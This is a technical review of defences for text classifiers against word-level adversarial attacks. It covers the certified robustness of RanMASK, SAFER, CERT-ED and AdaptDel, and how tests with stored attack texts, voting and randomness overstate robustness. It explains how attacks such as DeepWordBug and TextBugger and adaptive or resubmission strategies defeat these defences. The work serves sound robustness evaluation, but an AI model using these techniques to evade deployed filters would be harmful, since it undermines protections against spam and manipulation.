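Let p be the share of all possible masked copies that the base classifier labels correctly, and suppose an attacker replaces d words without moving any others. Each masked copy of the original then has a counterpart in the altered text with the same positions visible. If all the changed words are hidden, the two copies are identical and get the same label. The attacker can only affect copies that show at least one changed word. Their share is

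Δ = 1 − C(h−d, k) / C(h, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The denominator counts all the ways to choose the visible words, and the numerator counts those that avoid every changed word.

Some of the copies that the attacker can affect may have had the wrong label already. If β is the share of them that had the right one, the attacker can take away at most βΔ of the vote. The correct label's share in the altered text, p′, therefore satisfies

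p′ ≥ p − βΔ.

If p − βΔ is above 0.5, the correct label keeps its majority and the text is safe. Since β can't exceed 1, the stricter condition p − Δ > 0.5 is sufficient. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) gives this stricter condition for masking.

The argument holds whatever the new words are, whether typos, synonyms or unrelated words. It is also pessimistic, because it counts every copy that shows a changed word as misclassified. Zeng and colleagues point out that a copy showing only some of the changed words often still gets the right label. With four possible labels, as on AG News, the correct one can also win with less than half of the vote.

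In practice, the defender has to estimate p, because a 40-word text with four visible words has 91,390 possible copies, and the number grows quickly for longer texts. Zeng and colleagues label 5,000 random copies and calculate a lower confidence bound, a value that p exceeds with 95% confidence. If 4,500 of the 5,000 copies get the right label, the estimate is 0.90 and the lower bound is about 0.893. The guarantee can still be wrong, but for a text that isn't safe, the procedure should give a false guarantee at most 5% of the time.

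The guarantee also applies to the vote over all possible copies, whereas the running system votes over only a sample of them. Zeng and colleagues used 100 copies per prediction when they ran attacks. If an attack reduces the correct label's share of the full vote to 51%, the guarantee still holds, but a sample of 100 copies could easily produce a majority for the wrong label.

### Forty words, four changes

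Take a text of 40 words in which an attacker changes four, and suppose that RanMASK leaves four words visible. The first visible word is an unchanged one with probability 36/40, the second with probability 35/39, and so on. The chance that a copy shows no changed word is

36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37 ≈ 0.644,

so Δ is about 0.356. With β = 1, the lower bound on p must exceed 0.856.

If 28 words stay visible instead, a copy hides all four changed words only about 0.5% of the time, and Δ is about 0.995. The lower bound would then have to exceed 1.495, but a probability can't exceed 1, so even a base classifier that labelled every copy correctly would get no guarantee.

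| Words visible, of 40 | Share masked | Δ for four changed words | Lower bound needed, with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.192 | 0.692 |
| 4 | 90% | 0.356 | 0.856 |
| 6 | 85% | 0.493 | 0.993 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.607 | Impossible |
| 20 | 50% | 0.947 | Impossible |
| 28 | 30% | 0.995 | Impossible |

The certified radius of a text is the largest number of changes for which the guarantee holds. The table below lists the requirements when four of the 40 words are visible. Its last column sets β equal to p, as Zeng and colleagues do.

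| Words changed | Δ | Lower bound needed, with β = 1 | Lower bound needed, with β = p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.556 |
| 2 | 0.192 | 0.692 | 0.619 |
| 3 | 0.277 | 0.777 | 0.692 |
| 4 | 0.356 | 0.856 | 0.776 |
| 5 | 0.427 | 0.927 | 0.873 |
| 6 | 0.493 | 0.993 | 0.985 |
| 7 | 0.552 | Impossible | Impossible |

A text with a lower bound of 0.893 has a certified radius of four with β = 1.

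Longer texts hardly raise this limit if the masking rate stays the same. When a share ρ of the words is hidden, the chance that a copy hides all d changed words is roughly ρ to the power d, and this chance must be above one half. At 90% masking, the guarantee covers at most six changed words, whether the text has 40 words or 400. At 50% masking or less, it doesn't cover even one. An average IMDB review has 208 words, so to cover changes to ten percent of them, or 21 words, RanMASK could leave at most six words visible.

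### Is the estimate of β sound?

Zeng and colleagues present β as their main theoretical addition to Levine and Feizi's method. Any β below 1 makes the condition easier to meet. They estimate β as p, the correct label's share of the vote over all copies. For the text with 4,500 correct votes out of 5,000, this estimate raises the certified radius from four words to five.

The estimate suits an attacker who picks words at random, but real attackers such as DeepWordBug and TextBugger look for the words that matter most. The base classifier is more likely to be right when it can see one of those words, so β is higher than p for them.

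An invented example shows how the guarantee can fail when β is set to p. Suppose that a 40-word review has four words that reveal its sentiment, and that each copy shows four words. The base classifier correctly labels every copy that shows a revealing word, and 70% of the others, so p is 0.356 + 0.644 × 0.70 ≈ 0.807. With β = p, the calculation gives 0.807 − 0.807 × 0.356 ≈ 0.52, so the review counts as safe against four changes. But an attacker who replaces the four revealing words with words of the opposite sentiment could make the classifier mislabel every copy that shows one of them. Only 0.644 × 0.70 ≈ 45% of copies would then be labelled correctly, and with two possible labels the correct one would lose. Setting β to 1 gives 0.45, so the review correctly receives no guarantee.

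To support their estimate, Zeng and colleagues chose 200 random sets of positions for the changed words, measured β for each set using 10,000 masked copies, and found that the average was almost identical to p. However, this average would equal p for any classifier, apart from sampling error. A random set of positions is equally likely to overlap with any choice of k visible words, so averaging over random sets gives no masked copy extra weight. The experiment doesn't test what happens when an attacker chooses the positions. A sound estimate would need to use either the highest β over all possible sets or β = 1.

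No later paper appears to dispute this step directly, and some use the same approximation, including *MaskPure* (2024), a related defence for text classifiers, and *RobustMask* (2025), which applies masking to search ranking. *RobustMask* checks the approximation with a similar sampling experiment and finds slightly larger errors at low masking rates. Other researchers use the stricter form without discussing β. For example, *RS-Del* (2023), a paper on malware detection, gives a version of the masking guarantee for sequences of varying length that is equivalent to setting β to 1.

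### What masking costs in accuracy

Masking hides evidence for the correct label along with the attacker's words. A strong guarantee needs a high masking rate, so the base classifier must classify the text from a few scattered words.

Zeng and colleagues measured this trade-off with RoBERTa as the base classifier on 1,000 test texts per dataset. They report the median certified radius, which is the largest number of changed words for which certified accuracy is at least 50%. A misclassified text ranks below a radius of zero, so if the results for five texts are wrong, wrong, 1, 2 and 3, the median is 1.

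| Share masked | AG News, clean accuracy | AG News, median radius | SST-2, clean accuracy | SST-2, median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 50% | 95.7% | 1 | 89.3% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 83.3% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | None |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 | Not reported | Not reported |

Reaching a median of two words on SST-2 reduced accuracy more than reaching a median of five on AG News. Clean accuracy on SST-2 fell from 92.4% at 30% masking to between 81% and 83% at the masking rates that gave a median of two. Zeng and colleagues explain that the sentiment of a sentence often depends on very few words. If "love" is the only positive word in an otherwise neutral sentence, any masking rate above 50% hides it in most copies. News items usually contain several words that indicate the topic, so a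 few visible words are more likely to include one.

For this reason, Zeng and colleagues masked only 30% of the words when they attacked RanMASK on SST-2. No guarantee is possible at that rate, since a changed word stays visible in about 70% of the copies. In some of those tests, they also used a language model to mask unlikely words more often, on the theory that altered words tend to be unlikely. This violates the proof's requirement that every word have the same chance of being masked. Their reported SST-2 accuracy under attack therefore comes from a different version of RanMASK than the one with a certified median of two words.

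The medians are probably one word too high. The published procedure starts with zero changed words, adds one for as long as the condition holds, and returns the first number that fails instead of the last one that passes. The table lists a median of one word at 40% masking, where no guarantee is possible because a changed word would be visible in 60% of the copies. Its median of two words on SST-2 at 70% masking is also impossible for a sentence of average length. If every figure is one too high, the correct medians are four words on AG News and one on SST-2.

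A later test fits this explanation. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) retrained and recertified RanMASK on AG News and reports medians of two, four and four words at masking rates of 80%, 90% and 95%. Each is one word lower than the original medians of three, five and five, though differences in training could also have contributed. *MaskPure* repeats the original medians and reports a median of one word for its own method with only 10% of the words masked, which suggests its result has the same error.

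The estimate of β may inflate the medians further. It also explains less than Zeng and colleagues suggest. They use it to explain why their guarantee covers about 12% of the words in a news item, while Levine and Feizi's covers about 1% of the pixels in an image of a handwritten digit. But in the 40-word example, setting β to p instead of 1 adds only about one word to the certified radius.

### Guarantees for listed synonyms only

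RanMASK's guarantee covers any replacement word but limits how many words an attacker may change. The guarantee in *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) instead allows an attacker to change every word in the text, but only to synonyms from a fixed table. Two words count as synonyms if their counter-fitted vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

SAFER also takes a vote over altered copies, but it replaces words instead of masking them. Each word has a list of up to 100 related words, and each copy replaces the word with a random choice from that list. If an attacker changes "awful" to "dreadful", SAFER draws from the list for "dreadful" instead. The more the two lists overlap, the less the vote can change.

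Let qᵢ be the smallest share of word i's list that it has in common with the list of any of its synonyms. When every word may change, no label's share of the vote can move by more than

q = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_h.

The text is safe if the correct label's share exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2q, since an attack could lower the correct label's share by q and raise the runner-up's by q.

This works on long reviews because many of the lists are identical. SAFER groups words that are connected by chains of synonyms. If a group has fewer than 100 words, all its members share one list, and exchanging one member for another has no effect on the vote. Longer lists make more groups complete, but they also bring in words that fit the text less well. With a small convolutional network on IMDB, the results were:

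| Maximum words per list | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

SAFER's certified accuracy on IMDB reached 87.4% with BERT as the base classifier. SAFER and RanMASK guarantee robustness against different attackers, so this figure can't be compared directly with RanMASK's medians, though it looks far better. SAFER's guarantee covers only substitutions from a table of synonyms, so a single misspelling such as "nevre" puts a text outside it.

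Ye and colleagues suggest covering words outside the table by listing an "unknown word" token as a synonym of every word. This could cover misspellings for a classifier with a fixed dictionary, but only if the number of words the attacker may change is limited. An attacker who could change every word could turn a favourable review and an unfavourable one of the same length into identical strings of unknown words, and no classifier could label both correctly.

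### Deleting words to cover insertions

An attacker can also insert or delete words. Zeng and colleagues say that RanMASK can cover insertions "in theory" if the defender adds a blank to the original text wherever the attacker inserted a word, so that the two texts have the same length. But the defender doesn't know where the attacker will insert words, and the certified radius comes from votes on the original text without blanks. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that RanMASK doesn't cover deletions. Huang and colleagues conclude that inserting a single word voids any guarantee based only on substitutions.

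CERT-ED deletes words instead of masking them. It removes each word with the same probability, closes the gaps and takes a vote over many shortened copies. If it deletes "awful" from "The plot is awful" and both "aw" and "ful" from "The plot is aw ful", each copy contains only some part of "The plot is". The two texts can therefore produce identical copies even though their lengths differ. With masking, the copies would still differ in length, with four positions in one and five in the other.

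The guarantee covers edit distance counted in words, so each inserted, deleted or substituted word is one edit. If p₁ is a lower bound on the top label's share of the vote, p₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and δ the deletion rate, the certified radius is the largest whole number r for which

δ^r ≥ 1 − (p₁ − p₂)/2.

For instance, with a deletion rate of 90% and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.6. The certified radius is four edits, because 0.9⁴ (0.656) is above 0.6 and 0.9⁵ (0.590) is below it.

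CERT-ED extends the method of *RS-Del* from two labels to any number. *RS-Del* proves that deletion gives a slightly tighter bound than masking against substitutions if both hide the same share of the words and the correct label gets the same share of the vote. In the example of 40 words with four changed, the chance of hiding all four is 0.656 with deletion and 0.644 with masking.

In practice, the correct label's share differs between the two methods. On AG News at a rate of 90%, CERT-ED had a median radius of three edits and a clean accuracy of 91.7%, while RanMASK had a median radius of four words and a clean accuracy of 92.4%. Huang and colleagues suggest that masks help on short texts because they preserve the positions of the visible words. On longer texts at the same rate, both methods had a median of two on IMDB and six on both a set of emails for spam detection and a set of unreliable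 news articles. On satirical news, CERT-ED's median was five and RanMASK's was four. When the radii are equal, CERT-ED's guarantee is stronger because it also covers inserted and deleted words.

Long texts can lose a larger share of their words than short ones and still be recognizable, so a fixed deletion rate doesn't take full advantage of them. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate with the length of the text so that roughly the same number of words remains. If the minimum rate is 90% and the average text has 230 words, AdaptDel aims to keep 23 words, so a 460-word text loses 95%.

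Varying the rate complicates the proof because an attacker who adds or removes words also changes the deletion rate. AdaptDel therefore checks the worst case for every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions up to a given radius. On four datasets, the mean certified radius of AdaptDel and a version tuned separately for different text lengths was on average more than 50% larger than that of RanMASK and CERT-ED. Clean accuracy fell by at most 2%.

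### Which changes each guarantee covers

The table applies these guarantees to the changes DeepWordBug and TextBugger make, and lists how much of the certified radius each change uses.

| Change | Example | RanMASK | SAFER | CERT-ED and AdaptDel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling or look-alike character | "never" to "nevre" | 1 | Not covered | 1 |
| Replacement word | "awful" to "dreadful" | 1 | Covered if listed | 1 |
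| Inserted space | "awful" to "aw ful" | Not covered | Not covered | 2 |
| Space in place of a letter | "could" to "co ld" | Not covered | Not covered | 2 |

RanMASK's guarantee fits DeepWordBug's attack on word-level models well, because swapping, substituting, deleting or inserting a letter normally leaves the number of words unchanged. But the masks have to cover whole words, because RoBERTa's tokenizer may split a misspelled word into more fragments than the original, which would change the text's length for a defence that masked fragments. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting texts at spaces for both RanMASK and CERT-ED.

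TextBugger is harder to cover, because a single inserted space voids RanMASK's guarantee. CERT-ED counts the space as one substitution and one insertion, so the two splits in "The plot is aw ful and the jokes are wea k" count as four edits, although TextBugger changed only two words. SAFER doesn't reliably cover even the replacement words, because some may not be in its table.

A guarantee also covers only changes within its radius. At 90% masking, RanMASK can't certify more than six changed words, far fewer than DeepWordBug's default budget allows. Huang and colleagues note that CERT-ED could count characters instead of words, which would match DeepWordBug's budget, but their experiments used only words. To guarantee a label against thirty character edits, CERT-ED would have to delete almost 98% of the characters, leaving five or six from a 240-character news item.

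## Attacking the defence and not only the model behind it

For changes beyond a classifier's certified radius, researchers have to run an attack and count the texts that the classifier still labels correctly. That count depends on which system the attack used to search for changes. Besides the network that assigns the labels, a defended classifier may include a spelling corrector that cleans the text first, or a vote over many masked copies. If the search leaves out those parts, the attack tests only the network.

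*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences that draws mostly on image classifiers, recommends giving the attack access to the whole defence, asking why existing attacks might fail against it, and redesigning them accordingly. An attack built this way is called adaptive. Running a published attack with its default settings isn't enough, because its designers tuned it on older systems. The first tests of defences against DeepWordBug and TextBugger were weaker still, because they mostly reused texts that the attacks had prepared for an undefended classifier.

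### Old misspellings and a new spelling corrector

Gao and colleagues put an autocorrector, a small Python package, in front of a word-level LSTM that sorted news items into four topics. They gave this combined system the texts that DeepWordBug had altered to fool the LSTM alone. The LSTM's accuracy on unaltered texts was 88.5%. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Edit to each chosen word | Accuracy without the corrector | Accuracy with the corrector | Share of the loss recovered |
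|---|---|---|---|
| Insert one letter | 12.3% | 82.1% | 92% |
| Swap two letters | 14.8% | 77.3% | 85% |
| Substitute one letter | 12.3% | 74.9% | 82% |
| Delete one letter | 14.1% | 62.4% | 65% |
| Substitute two letters | 11.9% | 54.5% | 56% |
| Delete two letters | 14.3% | 33.7% | 26% |

Deleting a second letter did not strengthen the attack against the LSTM alone, because one deletion was usually enough to make a word unknown. Against the corrected system, it lowered accuracy from 62.4% to 33.7%, not far above the 25% that guessing would give. A corrector has to work out the intended word from the remaining letters, and it can miss the change when they spell a real word, as when "awful" loses its "f" and "u" and becomes "awl". Only an attacker who knew about the corrector would have a reason to delete two letters.

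The two-letter edits are therefore a simple adaptive attack, but Gao and colleagues chose them by hand. DeepWordBug itself still ranked the words without the corrector in place. Let F be the LSTM, C the corrector and y the correct label. The attack prepared each stored text x′ to achieve

F(x′) ≠ y,

and the test then asked whether F(C(x′)) ≠ y for that one text. A fresh attack would look for any text x″ within the budget for which

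F(C(x″)) ≠ y.

If the corrector turns "nver" back into "never", the classifier's confidence doesn't fall, and an attack on the whole system can then try a different edit. A stored text can't be changed in this way. Accuracy on stored texts is therefore an upper limit on accuracy against a good attacker, who could submit each stored text first and keep searching if it failed.

The 88.5% is the LSTM's clean accuracy without the corrector. Gao and colleagues don't report how the corrector affected unaltered news, which is full of names that it may wrongly change. They do mention that it was slow, because it couldn't process texts in batches, and that it removes deliberate misspellings, which can be a sign of tampering. After correction, the classifier can't distinguish the altered message from an ordinary one.

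The TextBugger group ran a similar test with a context-aware Microsoft spelling checker. On IMDB reviews, the checker reduced TextBugger's success rate against five targets from 70–100% to 21–32%, and DeepWordBug's from 35–68% to 10–16%. These too appear to be stored texts, because the group describes correcting texts that the attacks had already generated and counted how many changes of each kind the checker had undone. The group suggested that attackers could respond by using more replacement words, which the checker rarely corrected, but it didn't run that attack.

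### Retraining, and a comparison with no defence at all

Both groups also tried adversarial training. Gao and colleagues altered 20,000 training texts with DeepWordBug and trained the network for ten epochs (passes through the data) on these texts and their originals. Accuracy on altered texts rose from about 12% to 62%, and clean accuracy fell slightly. They probably prepared the altered test texts against the old network, since they don't describe a new attack on the retrained one and their summary refers to accuracy "on generated adversarial samples".

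TextBugger describes its test more explicitly. It added 2,000 altered texts to the training data and defined the attack's new success rate as the share of the altered texts that the retrained models mislabelled. That share was 11 to 28% across three datasets and three classifiers. The paper doesn't mention keeping the altered texts used for testing separate from those used for training, so the retrained models may have been tested on some of the texts they were trained on.

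These low rates look less impressive beside the same group's transfer tests, in which it altered reviews to fool one classifier and gave them to another that had no defence. On IMDB, the share of altered reviews that each classifier mislabelled was:

| Classifier | Undefended, reviews prepared on the other two classifiers | Retrained, stored reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 28.8% and 28.9% | 28.0% |
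| CNN | 20.3% and 23.8% | 15.7% |
| LSTM | 14.5% and 21.2% | 11.6% |

The three undefended classifiers resisted most texts that TextBugger had prepared for a different model, almost matching the retrained classifiers. Yet direct attacks on them succeeded 87 to 95% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because each retrained classifier was presumably tested on stored reviews prepared against its own earlier version, which should be harder to resist. Even so, some of the apparent benefit of retraining may come from testing with texts that weren't tailored to the retrained model.

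In their 2021 benchmark, Li and colleagues trained BERT on altered texts and then ran new TextBugger attacks that queried the retrained model. Robust accuracy on AG News was 43.3%, up from 23.5% for the undefended BERT, but the attack still succeeded on 53.9% of the texts.

On IMDB, TextBugger succeeded on 82.6% of the reviews against the retrained model, compared with 94.3% against the undefended one. Retraining roughly doubled the average number of queries, from 439 to 911, but the attack usually found another way to fool the model, which isn't possible when stored texts are reused. The classifiers and attack budgets differ from those of 2018, so reusing stored texts can't explain the whole gap between 82.6% and the earlier 12 to 28%. Running both kinds of test on the same retrained model would settle how large the effect of reuse is, but none of these papers reports both.

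A test can overstate a defence's robustness even when the attack is run anew against the defended model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns against testing a model with the same attack that supplied its training data, because the model may have adapted to that attack in particular. Li and colleagues also note that this kind of training requires the defender to know the attack in advance.

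### How a vote hides progress from the attack

Even a new attack on the complete system can give a misleading result if the classifier is smoothed. DeepWordBug, TextBugger and TextFooler all use small changes in confidence to guide their search, and many of those changes disappear when the classifier reports the share of votes for each label as its confidence.

Suppose that deleting "gripping" from a favourable review lowers the base classifier's confidence in "positive" from 0.97 to 0.84 on every altered copy. All 100 copies are still labelled "positive", so the reported confidence stays at 100%. Deleting "the" also leaves it at 100%, so the attack can't identify which word matters. The same problem arises when the attack tries replacements. Li and colleagues explain that if no candidate lowers the score, the attack leaves that word unchanged. It may therefore discard a change that would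 have flipped the label when combined with one more.

Zeng and colleagues used entropy to measure how divided the votes were on 1,000 AG News items at the start of a TextFooler attack. Entropy is 0 for a unanimous vote and rises as the votes spread out. The average was 0.006 for SAFER, which swaps in random synonyms. For RanMASK it was 0.025 at 5% masking and 0.587 at 90%. If each vote used 100 copies, one dissenting vote would give an entropy of about 0.06, so SAFER's average would mean that the vote was unanimous on at least nine items in ten.

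When votes are divided, the difficulty is noise. The classifier draws new random copies for every query, so two submissions of the same text can get different scores. If the true share of votes for a label is p and the classifier uses n copies, the standard error of the reported share is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

For a true vote share of p = 0.9 and n = 100 copies, the standard error is 3 percentage points. Ranking a word means comparing two such votes, and the error of the difference is about 4.2 points. The ranking will therefore often miss a word whose removal lowers the true share by 2 points, or place a harmless word near the top. Reducing the error of the difference to 1 point takes about 1,800 copies per query.

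### Averaged scores against votes

A smoothed classifier can also average the base classifier's scores over all the copies instead of counting votes. Li et al. and Zeng et al. average the logits, the raw scores a network computes before converting them into probabilities. An attacker can then detect a fall in confidence even when the predicted label stays the same for every copy.

Both papers compare the two methods on AG News with BERT as the base classifier. The TextFooler figures below come from Li and colleagues and the DeepWordBug figures from Zeng and colleagues. The papers share several authors, so the two sets of figures aren't fully independent.

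| Defence | Robust accuracy, TextFooler, averaged scores | TextFooler, votes | DeepWordBug, averaged scores | DeepWordBug, votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 78.6% | 31.9% | 78.4% |
| RanMASK, 5% masked | 21.5% | 68.6% | 23.4% | 77.1% |
| RanMASK, 90% masked | 37.9% | 47.9% | 39.6% | 51.8% |

Undefended BERT scored 19.1% under TextFooler and 16.6% under DeepWordBug, so RanMASK at 5% masking with averaged scores was only 2 to 7 points better than no defence. With votes, it appeared to be one of the most robust systems in the comparison. The two methods had identical accuracy on unmodified text in the benchmark, so voting mainly changed what the attack could observe.

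The choice also reverses the order, with RanMASK at 90% masking the best of the three under averaged scores and the worst under votes. Its votes are the most divided, so they give the attack the most information, which fits the entropy figures.

This could lead a defender to choose the wrong settings. Zeng and colleagues varied the masking rate from 5% to 90% on AG News. With averaged scores, robust accuracy generally rose with the masking rate and was highest at 90%. With votes, it started high at 5%, fell sharply until about 30% and then climbed again. A defender who saw only the results with votes might choose 5% masking, which barely reduces clean accuracy but can't guarantee that a label will stay the same if even one word is changed.

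Voting doesn't always give higher robust accuracy than averaging scores. On IMDB with 30% masking, RanMASK's robust accuracy under TextFooler was 18.0% with voting and 23.5% with averaging. Under DeepWordBug, voting did better, at 66.0% compared with 62.0%. All the IMDB results are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a sample of 200 reviews. The TextFooler gap would then be 11 reviews and could be due to chance.

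Both papers recommend averaging scores in research that aims to show that a defence works. Li and colleagues add that comparing voting defences with others may be unfair, because the literature lacked effective attacks on votes. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023) presents RSMI, a defence that adds random noise inside the network and masks the words that most influence the prediction. RSMI normally settles uncertain cases by a vote, but for the main tests Moon and colleagues averaged the scores instead, so as not to give "a false impression about the robustness".

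### Is a vote a real obstacle?

A service decides what it shows its users, and an attacker who can't see small changes in confidence has a harder job. Zeng and colleagues expect voting to help considerably in deployed systems. Moon and colleagues present it as a practical defence against attacks that need confidence scores, and they report what it added under TextFooler:

| Dataset and base model | Robust accuracy, averaged scores | Robust accuracy, votes |
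|---|---|---|
| IMDB, BERT | 56.4% | 77.2% |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 73.4% | 81.9% |
| AG News, BERT | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| AG News, RoBERTa | 74.1% | 86.1% |

An ordinary BERT classifier can hide its confidence without smoothing by returning only its label. This would reveal even less than a vote does, and TextFooler would have nothing to rank words by. A test of what random masking or random synonyms contribute should therefore use an undefended classifier that hides its scores equally well as the baseline.

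The obstacle also affects only some attackers. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute the averaged scores privately, and one with no access to scores can use a decision-based attack, which needs only the label. In the comparison by Guo and colleagues, such attacks fooled an undefended BERT far more often than TextBugger did, though with more changes to the text. Hiding the confidence scores therefore isn't enough to keep a classifier safe, although the comparison doesn't show how well these attacks would work against a vote.

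Averaging also has the drawback of testing a slightly different classifier. RanMASK's guarantee relies on each copy having one vote. It doesn't carry over to averaged logits, because logits have no upper limit and a few copies with extreme scores could outweigh the rest. A researcher can avoid this problem by using averaged scores to guide the search and the actual vote to decide whether the attack has succeeded. The reported accuracy is then that of the system the guarantee covers.

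### Lucky successes

Randomness can also make a defence look worse than it is. Suppose an attack on a two-label classifier has altered a review so that the correct label's true share of the vote is 55%. In a vote of 100 copies, the wrong label will win about 13% of the time. An attack that tries up to 20 versions with that same share, stopping at the first apparent success, has a 94% chance of finding one. If someone submits that version again, the classifier will probably label it correctly.

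With 1,000 copies per vote, the wrong label would win less than 0.1% of the time, and the chance of a lucky success in 20 attempts would be about 1%.

Moon and colleagues found this effect in their own results. They took the altered texts that had fooled RSMI and ran each through the classifier another 1,000 times. In a typical run, RSMI labelled most of them correctly. Results on unaltered texts, by contrast, hardly varied from run to run.

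Rechecking the texts afterwards does not show that RSMI's true robust accuracy is much higher than reported. The attack stopped at its first success and did not search for a text that would fool the classifier reliably. If the researchers had required a repeatable success, the attack would have continued, and some of those searches would have worked. Rechecking favours the defence, as stored texts do, because the attack cannot adapt.

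Whether a lucky success should count depends on the attacker. A plagiarist who can submit an essay only once needs a text that reliably evades detection. A spammer can send the same message to thousands of inboxes, and if the filter draws new random copies each time, a message with a 13% chance of passing will reach many people.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, analyse this second kind of attacker, who simply keeps resubmitting the same input. If the classifier is right with probability p each time, the chance that it is right N times in a row is

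p^N.

For the review above, p is about 0.87, so the classifier has a slightly less than even chance of getting all five submissions right. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting doesn't help the attacker.

Lucas and colleagues tested this on small photographs, using smoothing with random noise. They labelled 100,000 noisy copies of each image and grouped the labels into votes of different sizes. They compared the usual random version with one that fixed the random number generator's seed, so that every prediction used the same noise patterns. The random version was less robust against repeated submission at every vote size they tried, including the usual 100 copies.

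Lucas and colleagues also attacked both versions using gradients, and the two had almost the same robust accuracy once each vote included about five copies. They conclude that the protection comes from combining many predictions near the original image, not from the attacker's uncertainty about the noise.

The result was less clear for another defence, which adds noise to an image and then uses a generative model to remove it. Its robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised it to 83%, and using three matched the result with fresh noise. An attack can apparently exploit a single fixed pattern, but a few patterns make this much harder. A text classifier that always used the same 100 sets of masked positions would therefore probably lose little robustness, though Lucas and colleagues tested only images.

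### What a fair test needs

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends two steps for testing randomized defences. The attack should average over the randomness, so that it targets the classifier's typical behaviour rather than a single random draw. Researchers should also confirm that the attack succeeds when they fix the randomness. If it still fails, something besides the randomness is also limiting it, and a high robust accuracy may only reflect a weak attack.

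Averaging over the randomness takes more copies per query. One would expect this to help the defender, since larger votes are more stable, but Moon and colleagues found the opposite. They tested a simplified model that masked a few random tokens and had no noise inside the network. The attack's success rate was:

| Tokens masked in each copy | 1 copy per query | 5 copies | 10 copies | 50 copies |
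|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 98.0% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 3 | 70.1% | 86.3% | 90.1% | 92.8% |
| 5 | 68.4% | 86.3% | 90.7% | 96.3% |

With one copy per query, the scores were so noisy that they often misled the attack. More copies reduced the noise and exposed weaknesses the model already had. Moon and colleagues attribute most of the apparent robustness with one copy to the noise misleading the attack. If robust accuracy falls as the number of copies rises, noise may have been inflating it, so researchers should add copies until it stops changing.

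Evaluations often use fewer masked copies because of the computation required. In the benchmark, TextBugger made an average of 627 queries per AG News item against RanMASK at 90% masking. With 100 copies per query, that is almost 63,000 runs of the base classifier for each item, or about 63 million for a sample of 1,000. With 1,800 copies, the same sample would take more than a billion runs. Li and colleagues used 100 copies on AG News but only 16 on the longer IMDB reviews. An attack can reduce the computation by screening candidates with few copies and using many only for the most promising ones.

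Before it stops, the attack should submit the altered text several more times, with new random copies each time, and continue searching if the wrong label doesn't win often enough. The researcher has to set that threshold in advance and report it. A majority of repetitions is a suitable threshold for the plagiarist, while one success in N submissions is enough for the spammer.

The search method also has to suit the defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises including at least one attack that uses only the predicted label. Such a decision-based attack can start from a heavily altered text that the classifier already mislabels and then undo as many changes as possible, so a unanimous vote for the correct label on the original text doesn't stop it. It still needs the repeated checks, because it ends close to the point where the label changes, where the votes are most evenly split.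 Zeng and colleagues say that SAFER's accuracy falls significantly against attacks that change several words at once, since a group of changes can shift votes that no single change would, but they give no figures.

When researchers run several attacks, they should combine the results text by text. Suppose DeepWordBug and TextBugger each leave 60% of the texts correctly labelled. The classifier withstands both attacks on 60% of the texts if the attacks fool the same ones, but on only 20% if they fool entirely different ones. Reporting the lower of the two separate accuracies would give 60% in either case.

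Even with better attacks, the measured accuracy may be far above the worst case. Chen and colleagues found that randomness, including random masking, can obstruct even a strong attack on a language model without making the model robust. They recommend also calculating a guaranteed lower limit.

The guide also suggests increasing the attack's budget until it should succeed, a test that needs no knowledge of the defence. With enough changes, accuracy should fall at least to the level of guessing. RanMASK at 5% masking hides about two words of an average AG News item, yet it kept 77.1% accuracy under DeepWordBug when it combined predictions by voting. If Zeng and colleagues used the library's default limit of thirty character edits, the attack could have misspelled most of the words in each item. Masking would have hidden few of those misspellings, so the classifier is unlikely to be that robust.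 When it averaged scores instead of counting votes, its accuracy was 23.4%.

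## Why guaranteed and measured accuracy are reported together

An attack may miss changes that would have fooled the classifier, so empirical robust accuracy tends to be too high. Certified accuracy tends to be too low, because a text can be safe even when the proof is too weak to show it. True robust accuracy lies between the two figures if both describe the same classifier facing the same changes, but many papers report both without meeting that condition.

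### A floor and a ceiling

Let B(x) be the set of all versions of a text x that an attacker may produce, including x itself. True robust accuracy is the share of test texts for which the classifier labels every version in B(x) correctly. Every text with a valid guarantee belongs to that share, and every text in that share survives any attack that stays within B(x). Therefore

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

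Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 texts correctly. For 40 of these, a proof guarantees that changing up to two words won't change the label. An attack limited to two words makes the classifier mislabel 30 of the others, which leaves 60 correct, so true robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%. The other 20 correctly labeled texts have no guarantee, but the attack failed on them. A better attack might succeed on some of them, and a tighter proof might cover others.

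Finding the exact robust accuracy would mean checking every allowed version of each text. With a dictionary of 50,000 words, a 40-word text has about 6 × 10²³ versions in which exactly four words differ. In *SoK*, a survey of guaranteed robustness, Li, Xie and Li (2020) explain that attacks overestimate the true value and proofs underestimate it. They also point out that a text without a guarantee isn't necessarily vulnerable, since the method of proof may be too loose.

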